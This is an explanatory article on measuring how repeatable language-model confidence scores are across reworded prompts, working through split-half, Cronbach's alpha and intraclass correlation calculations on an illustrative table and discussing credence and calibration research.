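# Reliability coefficients for language model confidence across paraphrased prompts

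## What is a language model's confidence, and why ask for it in several wordings?

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes how probable each possible next word is. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. Some of their answers are wrong, and users who cannot check every answer would like to know which ones to check. Researchers have therefore developed several ways to give an answer a confidence score, a number between 0 and 1 that represents the model's confidence that the answer is correct. Rewording a prompt can change this score even when the meaning stays the same. Psychologists have long had the same problem with questionnaires, where responses to items meant to measure one thing can disagree. They study this problem with statistics called reliability coefficients, which can also be applied to tables of confidence scores.

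In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) asked the language model Mistral-123B which element with an atomic weight of 22, named for major figures in Greek mythology, has the symbol Ti. They worded the instruction to answer in ten ways, such as "Answer the question with minimal words" and "Provide an answer for the question without explanation". The model answered titanium every time, but when a second prompt asked for its confidence in that answer, it wrote 1.00 in five cases and 0.00 in the other five.

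Chance does not explain the split, because the experimenters had the model choose the most probable next word at every step. The question contains an error (22 is titanium's atomic number, and its atomic weight is about 48), which may have left the model almost undecided between two verdicts. But all ten prompts contained that error. Xia and colleagues offer the case as an illustration, but most of the stated confidence in their study barely changed when they reworded the instruction to answer.

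Cases like this raise two questions. How repeatable are confidence scores across wordings that mean the same thing? And if the scores shift, does any single score show how strongly the model believes its answer, supposing that a model believes anything?

### Five ways to obtain a score

Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, explain three of the common methods with the same example question, who directed *Fight Club*. Two other methods need access to the model's probabilities for its own answer or to its internal workings.

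One measure of a model's confidence in an answer is token probability. Models handle text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position they output a probability for every token in their vocabulary. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If "David" has probability 0.90 after the question and "Fincher" has 0.98 after "David", the answer has 0.90 × 0.98, or about 0.88. Long answers would score low merely for being long, so Xia and colleagues average the logarithms of the token probabilities. Converted back to a probability, the average here is about 0.94. This method scores a particular string of words, so "Fincher" and "It was David Fincher" split the probability between them even though they are the same answer.

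A model's confidence can be measured by showing it the question and the proposed answer in a second prompt and asking whether the answer is true or false. The score, usually written P(True), is the probability of the token "True" divided by the combined probability of "True" and "False". However, in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) used only the models' text interface, and their P(True) is a number that the model writes in a second reply.

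A model's **stated confidence** is its response to a question such as "How confident are you that Fincher directed Fight Club?" The model might write 75%, either in the same reply as the answer itself or in response to a later prompt. Some prompts instead offer a list of phrases, which the researchers convert to numbers. In one list, "Almost No Chance" becomes 0.02 and "Almost Certain" becomes 0.95. This method works on any model that accepts text, including those whose makers keep the output probabilities private. But the model generates the number as text, and Keeling and Street point out that under ordinary random sampling the number is one of several that the model could have produced, each with its own probability.

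A probe is a small, separate classifier trained on a model's hidden states, the lists of numbers the model computes for each token between input and output. It takes a hidden state as input and outputs a score. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, compare this to inferring from a brain scan alone whether a person believes a claim. The choice of hidden state matters a good deal. In the study by Xia and colleagues, one probe uses the state at the last token of the answer, and another uses the state at the last token of the question. The second probe's score cannot depend on the answer because the model hasn't written it yet. Researchers train both probes on questions whose correct answers they already know.

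**Agreement among sampled answers.** The experimenter asks the same question many times with random sampling and scores each answer by how often it appears. If 95 of 100 answers are David Fincher, his score is 0.95. If 40 are Fincher, 35 Sofia Coppola and 25 Quentin Tarantino, Fincher's score is 0.40. The scores depend partly on the experimenter's settings, above all the temperature, which controls how often less probable tokens appear. Near zero, the model gives the same answer almost every time, whatever the question. Keeling and Street suggest a temperature of 1, with no cut-off for improbable tokens, as the least arbitrary choice because it leaves the trained model's probabilities unchanged.

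A model's answers can also agree when they are wrong. Meyer and colleagues collected three extra answers to each of 99 trivia questions from two recent models. All three extra answers repeated the original error on four of the nine questions DeepSeek Flash got wrong and on two of the eight Claude Sonnet 5 got wrong.

The questions on which scores change with the wording differ from method to method. Besides the titanium case, Xia and colleagues give an example in which Qwen-14B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, correctly names the anode as the electrode where oxidation occurs. The table shows the lowest and highest score across the ten instructions. It omits agreement because the study excluded that method, whose measures already depend on comparing several responses.

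| Score | Titanium (Mistral-123B) | Anode (Qwen-14B) |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability of the answer | 0.79 to 1.00 | 0.72 to 1.00 |
| P(True) | 0.01 to 0.84 | 0.00 to 1.00 |
| Stated confidence | 0.00 to 1.00 | 0.95 throughout |
| Probe at the end of the answer | 0.00 to 0.98 | 0.98 to 1.00 |
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.42 to 0.76 | 0.88 to 0.95 |

On the anode question, stated confidence looks very steady while P(True) flips between its two extremes. Someone who looked only at stated confidence would have called the titanium score unstable and the anode score stable. Meyer and colleagues conclude from their own comparison that the methods are not interchangeable measurements of one underlying quantity. In that comparison, DeepSeek Flash's average P(True) was 0.776 although 90.9% of its answers were right, while the confidence it stated along with its answers was much better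 calibrated. We can therefore infer little about the reliability of one kind of score from a reliability coefficient for another.

### Credence, and what it would take to report one

A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, usually represented by a probability. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) distinguish it from a belief about a probability. Someone with a credence of 99% that Paris is in France believes very strongly that Paris is in France, which is different from believing that there is a 99% chance that it is.

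Philosophers disagree about what a credence is. Mentalists take it to be a real psychological state that helps to cause behaviour, while behaviourists take it to be a number that a theorist derives from an agent's pattern of choices. Keeling and Street argue that researchers who attribute credences to language models must have the mentalist view in mind, since the evidence they cite is reported numbers and answer counts, and rarely consistent choices. *Doxastic Gradualism Without Credences* (2025) instead defends the view that confidence is a feeling about one's own thinking, with no graded beliefs behind it. If that is right, even an honest report of confidence would not be reporting a credence.

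On the mentalist view, a confidence score reports a credence only if the model has that credence and the score depends on it, rising and falling with it and not with unrelated features of the prompt. Keeling and Street think it plausible that models have credences but find the evidence inconclusive. They also doubt that current methods would detect any credences models have.

With people there is a standard way to make the report track the state, which is to pay for accuracy. Suppose a forecaster announces a probability *x* and receives 1 − (1 − *x*)² dollars if the claim turns out true and 1 − *x*² dollars if it turns out false. If her credence is *p*, she expects to receive

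*p*[1 − (1 − *x*)²] + (1 − *p*)(1 − *x*²) = 1 − *p* + *p*² − (*x* − *p*)²

and this is largest when *x* = *p*. A forecaster with a credence of 0.7 who announces 0.9 expects to lose four cents by it. The quantity that sets the payment, the squared gap between forecast and outcome, is the Brier score. Herrmann and Levinstein see no way to carry the method over to language models. A model cannot receive the money, and nobody knows whether it would care about money if it could.

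Hofweber and colleagues propose to go through the token probabilities instead. They put the question "Is it the case that *p*?" to the model, add up the probabilities of every way of assenting ("yes", "yeah", "indeed") and of every way of dissenting, and define

credence in *p* = P(assent) / (P(assent) + P(dissent)).

Dividing by the sum removes the probability that goes to evasive replies, such as a refusal to discuss the topic. The result is close to P(True). The definition covers only what a model's answers reveal, because it would fail for a model that had learned to lie. It also depends on one wording of the question. If "Is it true that *p*?" gave a different ratio, a defender of the definition would need a reason to prefer the first question to the second.

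Asking for a model's confidence in several wordings is useful because a credence is attached to a claim, and the same claim can be worded in many ways. Herrmann and Levinstein require of any belief-like representation that rephrasing a sentence without changing its meaning should not change the extracted belief. "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" should get the same number. If they get different numbers, something besides credence in the claim has affected the score. This condition can be met to different degrees, and people do not meet it perfectly either, so a small difference between wordings does not show that there is no belief to measure.

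Asking in several wordings is also useful in practice, because software that accepts answers above a fixed score and sends the rest for checking will treat some answers differently if the prompt changes. In the study by Meyer and colleagues, switching to an equivalent request for confidence moved 4% to 9% of answers across a threshold of 0.8.

### Repeatable is not the same as informative

A score that never moves is easy to produce. Suppose a model writes 95% after every answer, whatever the question and whatever the wording:

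| Question | Answer | Wording A | Wording B | Wording C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 2 | right | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 3 | wrong | 95% | 95% | 95% |

These scores are perfectly repeatable, and they give the user no help in finding the wrong answer.

A model is well calibrated when its confidence scores match how often its answers are correct. Among answers with a score of 95%, about 95% should be right. In the table, two out of three are right, so the scores are about 28 percentage points too high. The usual summary measure is expected calibration error, which is calculated by grouping answers with similar scores and averaging the gaps between score and frequency across the groups. A model that wrote 95% every time and answered 95 out of 100 questions correctly would have no calibration error.

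It would still lack discrimination, which is how well the scores separate correct answers from incorrect ones. The common measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. If all the scores are equal, AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing.

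Xia and colleagues ran a simulation showing that a confidence score can do well on one of these properties while failing on another. In a setting where half the answers were right, a rule that assigned 0.5 to every answer had a calibration error of 0.00 and an AUROC of 0.50. A second rule scored each answer using only the difficulty of the question. Its calibration error was 0.01 and its AUROC was 0.83, which would look respectable in most evaluations, although it gave right and wrong answers to the same question the same score.

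None of this shows whether a score matches the model's internal uncertainty. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how models assess themselves, uses the term "faithful calibration" for agreement between the uncertainty a model expresses and its internal uncertainty. If a model is internally very confident in a false claim and writes 95%, the report is faithful, even though it misleads the user.

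People have used the word "reliability" for nearly all of these things. Forecasters call one component of the Brier score reliability. It is the average squared gap between a confidence score and the frequency of correct answers at that score, so it measures calibration, and its best possible value is zero. More loosely, a reliable answer is one that is likely to be correct, and a reliable system is one people can trust.

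Psychometricians, who study the measurement of mental traits, define reliability more narrowly, as the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from differences between the things measured rather than from error. Classical test theory makes this precise by treating each score as a true score plus an error. The true score is an average over imagined repetitions of the measurement and need not be correct. Under this definition, the table of 95s has no reliability coefficient because its scores do not vary.

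## How is a reliability coefficient calculated for questions asked in several wordings?

Suppose a model has answered four questions, and a researcher asks for its confidence in each answer in three wordings. Wording A could be "How confident are you in this answer, from 0 to 100?", wording B "What is the percent chance that this answer is right?" and wording C "Rate how sure you are of this answer on a scale from 0 to 100." Here are some made-up scores:

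| Question | A | B | C | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54 | 56 | 40 | 50 |
| 2 | 56 | 74 | 50 | 60 |
| 3 | 70 | 84 | 56 | 70 |
| 4 | 80 | 86 | 74 | 80 |
| Mean | 65 | 75 | 55 | 65 |

The answers rank in the same order in all three columns, but scores under wording B average 20 points higher than under wording C. The reliability of these scores ranges from 0.52 to 0.96, depending on the formula. The formulas differ mainly in whether they give the reliability of a single score or of an average of three, and in whether they count the 20-point gap as error.

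### True scores and errors

With *X* for an observed score, *T* for its true score and *E* for the error, the model of classical test theory is

*X* = *T* + *E*

Lord and Novick's textbook *Statistical Theories of Mental Test Scores* (1968) gave classical test theory its standard form, which defines the true score as the expected value over independent repetitions. Sijtsma and Pfadt (2021), in *Part II*, emphasise that this definition is purely operational. The true score belongs to a particular person, test and set of conditions, and nothing inside the person has to correspond to it. A language model's true score of 60 therefore does not imply that the model has a credence of 0.6.

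People remember their earlier answers, so a questionnaire can rarely be repeated independently. Ellis (2021), in *A Test Can Have Multiple Reliabilities*, recounts that Lord and Novick cite a thought experiment in which the person is brainwashed between repetitions. With a language model, a researcher can avoid the memory problem by starting a new conversation. But Ellis also argues that a true score is ill-defined until someone specifies what may change between repetitions. For the table, we can define a repetition as asking the question in a new wording from a large pool of acceptable ones, with everything else held constant. The true score for question 2 is then its average over the whole pool, and the row mean of 60 estimates that average from three wordings.

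The definition implies that errors average zero and are uncorrelated with true scores. The theory also assumes that errors in different columns are uncorrelated with each other, which requires the measurements to be independent. This condition would fail if something in the prompt raised the score for question 2 under both wording A and wording B.

Since errors are uncorrelated with true scores, the two variances add up to the variance of the observed scores, which gives the formula

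reliability = Var(*T*) / Var(*X*) = 1 − Var(*E*) / Var(*X*)

The variances are taken across questions. If the true scores have a variance of 160 and the errors a variance of 40, the reliability is 160/200, or 0.8.

Nobody can observe *T*, but parallel forms make it possible to calculate reliability without it. Two wordings are parallel if every question has the same true score under both and the observed scores have the same variance. Their errors are uncorrelated, so the covariance between the two columns is just Var(*T*). Dividing it by Var(*X*), which is the same for both columns, gives their correlation, which is therefore the reliability of either one. Wordings B and C do not look parallel, because B's scores are 12 to 28 points higher than C's on every question.

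### Split halves and the Spearman-Brown formula

Psychologists usually have only one version of a test. Until the 1950s, according to Sijtsma and Pfadt, they mostly estimated its reliability by splitting the test into two halves and correlating the scores. This correlation gives the reliability of half a test. The full test should be more reliable, because errors partly cancel when more measurements are averaged.

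The correction comes from two papers in the same volume of the *British Journal of Psychology*. Spearman (1910), in *Correlation Calculated from Faulty Data*, wanted to remove the effect of "accidental" measurement errors on correlations. Brown (1910), in *Some Experimental Results in the Correlation of Mental Abilities*, investigated how strongly simple mental abilities correlate.

To derive their formula, suppose the two halves are parallel and correlate at *r*, so that *r* = Var(*T*) / (Var(*T*) + Var(*E*)). Averaging the halves leaves the true-score variance as it was and cuts the error variance in half. The reliability of the average is

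Var(*T*) / (Var(*T*) + Var(*E*)/2) = 2*r* / (1 + *r*).

By the same reasoning, the average of *k* parallel measurements has a reliability of *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

If the researcher had used only wordings A and B, each half would be a single wording. The two columns correlate at 0.848, and the formula raises this to 0.918. With A and C, the correlation is 0.951, which the formula raises to 0.975. None of these figures would change if someone added 20 points to every score in one column, because a correlation does not depend on the average of either variable.

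Three wordings cannot be split into equal halves, and larger sets can be split in many ways. The ten instructions that Xia and colleagues used could be divided into two groups of five in 126 ways, each of which could give a different result. Sijtsma and Pfadt note that psychologists never agreed on the best way to split a test, or on which of several correction formulas to use afterwards.

### Cronbach's alpha

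Cronbach's alpha uses all the columns at once. If the wordings differ only by constant shifts and independent errors, the covariance between any two columns is an estimate of the true-score variance, as with parallel forms. In the table, the covariances are 142.67 for A and B, 166.67 for A and C, and 169.33 for B and C, with an average of 159.56.

Now add up the scores in each row. The sum over *J* wordings contains the true score *J* times, so its true-score variance is *J*² times the average covariance. Alpha is the ratio of this to the variance of the observed sums:

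alpha = *J*² × average covariance / variance of the sums

The sums are 150, 180, 210 and 240, and their variance is 1500. Alpha is therefore 9 × 159.56 / 1500, or 0.957. The mean of the three scores has the same alpha as the sum, because dividing every sum by three divides both the numerator and the denominator by nine.

Software and textbooks usually give an equivalent formula that needs only variances:

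alpha = *J*/(*J* − 1) × (1 − sum of the column variances / variance of the sums)

The column variances are 150.67, 188 and 204, which add up to 542.67, and 1.5 × (1 − 542.67/1500) is again 0.957.

Cronbach did not claim to have invented coefficient alpha. Sijtsma (2009) recounts in *On the Use, the Misuse, and the Very Limited Usefulness* that Kuder and Richardson published a version for right-or-wrong items in 1937, Hoyt reached the same result through analysis of variance in 1941, and Guttman derived the general formula in 1945. Cronbach (1951) showed in *Coefficient Alpha and the Internal Structure of Tests* that alpha is the mean of all the split-half coefficients, so nobody has to choose a split.

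To see why, suppose the number of wordings is even. For one split into equal halves, the alpha formula applied to the two half-scores gives four times the covariance between the halves, divided by the variance of the total. The covariance between the halves is the sum of (*J*/2)² covariances between individual columns. Over all possible splits, every pair of columns falls in opposite halves as often as any other pair, so the covariance between the halves averages (*J*/2)² times the average covariance between columns, and four times that is the numerator of alpha.

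Cortina (1993) points out that if the split-half coefficients are calculated with the Spearman-Brown formula, alpha equals their average only when all the columns have the same standard deviation. The difference is small in the example. For wordings A and B alone, the Spearman-Brown value is 0.918 and alpha is 0.915.

Kuder and Richardson's version, known as KR-20, is alpha for yes/no scores. If yes counts as 1 and no as 0, the variance of a column is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the proportion of yeses, and the formula becomes

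KR-20 = *J*/(*J* − 1) × (1 − sum of *p*(1 − *p*) / variance of the sums).

Suppose a program accepts any answer with a score of at least 70. It accepts the answers to questions 3 and 4 under wording A, questions 2, 3 and 4 under B, and only question 4 under C. The four answers are accepted 0, 1, 2 and 3 times. These counts have a variance of 1.25, and the column variances add up to 0.625, dividing by four in both cases. KR-20 is therefore 1.5 × (1 − 0.625/1.25), or 0.75. In this table, the decisions to accept or reject are less reliable than the scores they are based on.

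Alpha can also be negative. Sijtsma notes that this sometimes happens when a questionnaire mixes positively and negatively worded items and the researcher forgets to reverse-score the negative ones. The same mistake would be easy to make if one of the prompts asked how likely an answer is to be *wrong*.

### When alpha is too low or too high

Alpha equals the reliability of the sum if the columns meet two conditions. Their errors must be uncorrelated, and their true scores may differ only by a constant:

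true score under wording *j* = true score under wording *k* + constant

Psychometricians call this second condition essential tau-equivalence, where tau stands for the true score. Factor analysis models each column as a multiple of a common factor plus other influences. Under this condition the multiples, called loadings, are equal, so a one-point rise in the factor raises the true score by the same amount in every column. Wording B can still score 20 points higher than wording C on every question, and some wordings can be noisier than others.

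If the loadings differ but the errors remain uncorrelated, alpha is too low. This could easily happen with confidence scores, since one wording might lead a model to use only a narrow part of the scale. For example, if the true scores are perfectly correlated but have a standard deviation of 15 points under two wordings and 3 points under a third, and the errors have a standard deviation of 5 points under all three, the reliability of the sum is 0.94 but alpha is 0.81. Yes/no scores nearly always have this problem. Sijtsma and Pfadt point out that the loadings cannot be equal if the columns contain different proportions of yeses, as they did for the accept-or-reject decisions.

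The shortfall also occurs in real questionnaires. Sijtsma analysed how 828 people living near a foul-smelling factory answered eight questions about coping with the smell. Alpha was 0.778, while the greatest lower bound, which is the smallest reliability consistent with the observed covariances if errors are uncorrelated, was 0.852.

Sijtsma recommended reporting the greatest lower bound instead of alpha. Revelle and Zinbarg (2009), in *Coefficients Alpha, Beta, Omega, and the GLB*, preferred omega, a coefficient based on a factor model in which loadings can differ. McNeish (2018), in *Thanks coefficient alpha, we'll take it from here*, objects that alpha's assumptions are unrealistic and that violating them often makes measures look less reliable than they are. Sijtsma has since become more cautious about the greatest lower bound. He and Pfadt cite simulations in which 78% to 100% of its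 estimates exceeded the true reliability, and they defend alpha as a mild safeguard against overestimating reliability.

Alpha can be far lower than reliability. Sijtsma and Pfadt give the example of adding up each person's shoe size, intelligence and blood sugar level. These are almost uncorrelated, so alpha is close to zero. But measuring each one again would give much the same result, so the sum is highly reliable.

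A more realistic version of this case can occur with language models. If a model always chooses the most probable next word, repeating a prompt exactly should give the same score. A researcher who treated wordings A, B and C as fixed and counted only exact reruns as repetitions would then find no error. The reliability of the three-wording mean would be 1, and 0.957 would be an underestimate. This is a legitimate use of the classical definition, but the researcher could not learn from it what would have happened with other wordings.

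Ellis instead recommends interpreting the columns as a random sample from a large pool. Alpha then estimates how much of the variance in the average score comes from differences in the pool-wide averages. This interpretation fits prompts better because researchers rarely care about three particular wordings. It is also closer to Cronbach's view. In 1951 he described alpha as an estimate of the correlation between two random samples of items, and he later rejected the textbook description of alpha as a lower bound.

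However, a small sample of wordings can be unrepresentative. Ellis simulated a pool of yes/no items that measured two unrelated traits, drew 1000 tests of five items each, and gave every test to 10,000 simulated people. Alpha ranged from 0.16 to 0.75 across the tests. Items in this simulation correspond to wordings, and people correspond to questions. Adding more people would not have narrowed the range much, because the variation came from which items were drawn.

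Using too few questions can also make the estimate of alpha too low on average. Sijtsma and Pfadt report that, under essential tau-equivalence and with normally distributed scores, the estimate of 1 − alpha is too large on average by a factor of (*N* − 1)/(*N* − 3), where *N* is the number of questions. With 100 questions, the factor is only 1.02. With four, it is 3, so if the true alpha were 0.957, the average estimate would be only about 0.87, and individual estimates would vary widely around that average. Four questions are enough to show how the arithmetic works, but too few to support conclusions about a model.

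The claim that alpha can be too high, apart from such sampling error, is more controversial. Suppose all three wordings follow the same worked example, which raises the model's confidence on some questions and lowers it on others. The quantity the researcher wants to measure has a variance of 100, the effect of the example has a variance of 50, and the separate error in each column has a variance of 50. Any two columns then have a covariance of 150, and alpha is 0.90, but the intended quantity accounts for only 60% of the variance in the sum. Critics of alpha would call the effect of the example a correlated error and say that alpha overestimates the reliability.

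Sijtsma and Pfadt reject this description. They argue that in classical theory any systematic influence belongs to the true score, and that reliability always refers to one test given to one group under one procedure. The same questionnaire may have one reliability when filled in next to loud machinery and another in a quiet room. On their view, the prompts with the worked example do have a reliability of 0.90. Ellis adds that true scores can always be defined so that the errors are uncorrelated. He concludes that this part of the theory cannot be tested, and Sijtsma and Pfadt discuss this claim in *Rejoinder*.

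Both sides can accept the arithmetic, since they disagree about what to call a true score. The critics' figure of 0.60 is the relevant one for someone interested in credence, but it cannot be calculated from the table of scores, because a shared effect of the prompt and a real difference in credence both appear as covariance between the columns.

A high alpha does not establish that the wordings measure one thing. Sijtsma constructed three six-item tests with the same alpha of 0.533. In the first, all the items were equally related. In the second, they formed two unrelated groups of three, and in the third, three unrelated pairs. Alpha depends on the average covariance, so different patterns can produce the same value. Researchers have to look at the individual covariances to tell whether six wordings measure the same thing.

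### Consistency and absolute agreement

The University of Vermont's *Intraclass Correlation* gives an example in which two people rate 15 others on intellectual responsiveness, and one gives everybody about 5 points more than the other does. The raters agree about who is best and worst, but not about the scores. The gap between wordings B and C raises the same issue. Whether it matters depends on how someone will use the ratings.

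*Forming Inferences About Some Intraclass Correlation Coefficients* (McGraw and Wong, 1996) reviews several forms of intraclass correlation, all of which divide the variance between the things measured, here the questions, by that variance plus error. A consistency coefficient leaves constant shifts between wordings out of the error, and an absolute-agreement coefficient includes them. Consistency is therefore a relative kind of reliability that depends on how far apart the questions are on the scale each wording produces, while absolute agreement also requires the numbers themselves to match across wordings.

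The calculation starts with an analysis of variance, which divides the variation in the table among questions, wordings and a residual.

- The row means are 50, 60, 70 and 80, with a variance of 166.7. Multiplying by the three wordings gives a mean square for questions of 500.
- The column means are 65, 75 and 55, with a variance of 100. Multiplying by the four questions gives a mean square for wordings of 400.
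- The residual is what remains after allowing for rows and columns. Question 2 has a mean of 60 and wording B runs 10 points above the overall mean, so their combination should score 70. The actual score is 74, which leaves a residual of 4. The squares of all twelve residuals add up to 128. Dividing by (4 − 1) × (3 − 1) gives a residual mean square of 21.3.

The mean square for questions is partly residual noise, because noise makes the row means differ even if the questions do not. Subtracting the noise and dividing by the number of wordings leaves a variance between questions of (500 − 21.33)/3, or 159.56. This is the same as the average covariance in the calculation of alpha. Similarly, the variance between wordings is (400 − 21.33)/4, or 94.67. For a single score, the two coefficients are

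consistency = 159.56 / (159.56 + 21.33) = 0.882

absolute agreement = 159.56 / (159.56 + 94.67 + 21.33) = 0.579.

The same results come directly from the mean squares. If MSQ, MSW and MSR are the mean squares for questions, wordings and the residual, with *N* questions and *J* wordings, then

consistency = (MSQ − MSR) / (MSQ + (*J* − 1)MSR)

absolute agreement = (MSQ − MSR) / (MSQ + (*J* − 1)MSR + (*J*/*N*)(MSW − MSR)).

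Averaging three wordings divides the error variances by three. The consistency of the average is 159.56 / (159.56 + 7.11), or 0.957. This is alpha again, as Hoyt's method implies, and it also equals 1 − MSR/MSQ. Applying the Spearman-Brown formula with *k* = 3 to the single-wording consistency of 0.882 gives the same value. If the shifts count as error, the reliability of the average is 159.56 / (159.56 + 38.67), or 0.805.

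| | One wording | Average of three wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 0.882 | 0.957 (alpha) |
| Absolute agreement | 0.579 | 0.805 |

Reporting only alpha therefore makes the scores look more reliable in two ways. Alpha describes the reliability of an average of three wordings, and it ignores the 20-point difference between B and C. Adding the same number of points to every wording B score would not change alpha.

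These choices are sometimes right, such as when a researcher always averages the same three wordings to pick the least certain tenth of a model's answers for checking. Adding a constant to every score would not change which answers get picked. But the constant matters if a program accepts answers above 70, if a user compares scores from different prompts, or if someone reads 74% as the model's degree of belief. Those uses depend on the score itself, usually from one prompt, so 0.579 is the relevant figure.

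If a program paraphrases each question separately, the second version of question 1 has no particular connection with the second version of question 2. The column means are then meaningless, and there is no shift to separate from the residual. The one-way model, which the manual for the statistics program Stata lists alongside the two-way models, suits this design. It compares the variation between rows with all the variation within them. If the scores in the table had come from such a study, the one-way coefficient for a single score would be 0.525. Calculating alpha would make little sense, because its value would depend on the arbitrary order of the paraphrases.

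Coefficients with similar names can count different things as error. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on evaluating AI systems, uses tables with models as rows and test items as columns. Its generalizability coefficient counts differences in item difficulty as error. Ellis uses almost the same name for the quantity that alpha estimates, which excludes those differences. Readers can check the formula to see whether a published coefficient allows for shifts.

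### The error in a single score

The standard error of measurement shows how many points a score is likely to be off by, which a coefficient of 0.579 does not. It is the standard deviation of the scores multiplied by the square root of 1 − reliability, or equivalently the square root of the error variance. If shifts count as error, the error variance of one score is 94.67 + 21.33 = 116, and the standard error is about 10.8 points. If they do not, the standard error is 4.6 points. For the average of three wordings, the standard errors are 6.2 and 2.7 points, respectively.

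The standard error also depends less than the coefficients do on which questions the researcher chose. A reliability coefficient has the variance between questions in its numerator, so it changes with how similar the questions are, even if rewording affects the model's responses just as much.

One can check the figure of 10.8 without any analysis of variance. The three scores in each row have a variance of 76 for question 1, 156 for question 2, 196 for question 3 and 36 for question 4. The average is 116, and its square root is 10.8. The spread varies a good deal between questions, though, with a standard deviation of 14 points for question 3 and only 6 for question 4. Sijtsma criticises the usual standard error because it is applied to everybody as if the test measured everyone equally accurately, and classical test theory gives no reason to assume that it does. Psychologists have little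 choice, because they can rarely test the same person many times. But a researcher can ask a language model one question in fifty wordings and measure the spread for that question.

The estimate for the shifts is especially rough because it comes from only three column means. A fourth wording that averaged 95 would raise it considerably. In *Approximate Interval Estimation for a Certain Intraclass Correlation Coefficient*, Fleiss and Shrout derived an approximate confidence interval for cases where the raters (here, the wordings) are a random sample from a larger population. Calculating it requires all three mean squares, including the mean square for wordings, which alpha leaves out.

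For question 2, wording B gave a confidence score of 74, while the other two wordings gave 56 and 50. Alpha is still 0.957 because the average of the three wordings separates these four questions well. A high alpha therefore doesn't guarantee that the score from a single wording is close to what another reasonable prompt would have produced.

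## What counts as error when a prompt is rerun, reworded or given a new answer scale?

The gap between wordings B and C on question 2 of the made-up table may come entirely from their different words. But if the model samples its answers at random, sending wording B twice could also produce two different scores. Wording B also asks for a percent chance while wording C asks for a rating, and the model may use those scales differently. These explanations cannot be separated with only one score per question and wording.

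Cronbach and colleagues set out generalizability theory in 1972 for problems of this sort. In this theory, a facet is any condition of measurement that could have been different. Researchers choose which facets to vary, and a facet they hold constant adds nothing to the error they measure, however much varying it would have changed the scores.

### Six facets of a confidence score

| What changes | Coefficient that fits | What it leaves fixed |
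|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the identical prompt, rerun) | Test-retest correlation, or intraclass correlation across reruns | All wordings and the scale |
| Wording of the question | One-way intraclass correlation, if each question has its own paraphrases | Instruction, request for confidence, scale |
| Wording of the instruction to answer | Alpha or a two-way intraclass correlation | Question, request for confidence, scale |
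| Wording of the request for confidence | Parallel-forms correlation, alpha or a two-way intraclass correlation | Question, answer (if the prompt supplies it), scale |
| Answer scale | Correlation, or absolute agreement after converting to a common scale | Question, answer (if the prompt supplies it), rest of the request |
| Answer being rated | Intraclass correlation, but only across rewordings of the same answer | Question and all prompts |

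When each question is paraphrased separately, the first paraphrase of one question doesn't correspond to the first paraphrase of another. The paraphrases therefore don't form meaningful columns in a table of scores, and they need the one-way coefficient. Different wordings of a shared instruction, such as "Answer the question with minimal words", do form columns because each wording applies to every question.

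If the model answers again under each wording, its answer can change, and the scores in one row may then describe different answers. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) gave models 30 paraphrases of each question, along with several instructions and sampling settings. Across the settings, Llama models produced identical text only 34% of the time, although the researchers' labels for the responses agreed 85% of the time.

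Researchers can remove this complication by supplying the answer. The confidence prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) shows the model a question, four options and its earlier choice, and asks how likely that choice is to be correct. Any change in the score must then come from the wording of the request, the scale or the rerun.

That prompt also has an unusual scale, on which the model has to choose one of ten phrases, from "No chance" (0.0 to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1.0). A coarse scale can hide instability, because a model that would have written 91% under one wording and 98% under another can choose "Almost certain" both times. It can also exaggerate instability, because 89% and 91% correspond to different phrases.

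Studies often change the scale and the wording together. The variants listed by Xia and colleagues include one request for a number between 0.0 and 1.0 and another for a number between 0 and 10. Meyer and colleagues compared their original request with a paraphrase that specified a scale from 0 to 100, so some of the change they attribute to wording may come from the scale. The distinction could matter a good deal, because *Look It Up* (2025) found correlations of 0.84 to 0.88 between two wordings with the same scale, while *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.126 between two answer formats. However, the two studies used different models and questions.

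Changing the answer being rated differs from the other changes, because a good confidence score should change with the answer. Xia and colleagues sampled several answers to the question of which lens is thicker at the edges than in the middle. One model's token-probability score was 0.59 for "Concave lens" and 0.82 for "Concave". Both are the same correct answer, so the difference is error. The score for "Convex", which is wrong, was also 0.59. Counting the gap between right and wrong answers as error would favor a score that stays the same whatever the answer.

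### Rerunning the identical prompt

Psychologists give people the same test twice to find out whether a trait is stable over time. The interval matters, because people may remember their answers or change in the meantime. A language model keeps no memory between separate calls, so a researcher can rerun a prompt a hundred times in a minute. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) concludes that the purpose of retesting a model is instead to measure how much its output varies for a given input.

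The rows of the table usually differ as well. In a retest correlation for a questionnaire, each row is a person. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of the field, points out that studies of models often examine a single model, so here each row is a question. A correlation of 0.9 means that the questions the model was more confident about in one run were mostly the same in the next.

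Lin lists three sources of variation between runs. The most familiar is random sampling, which researchers can reduce by lowering the temperature. At temperature 0, models normally take the most probable token at every step, which is called greedy decoding.

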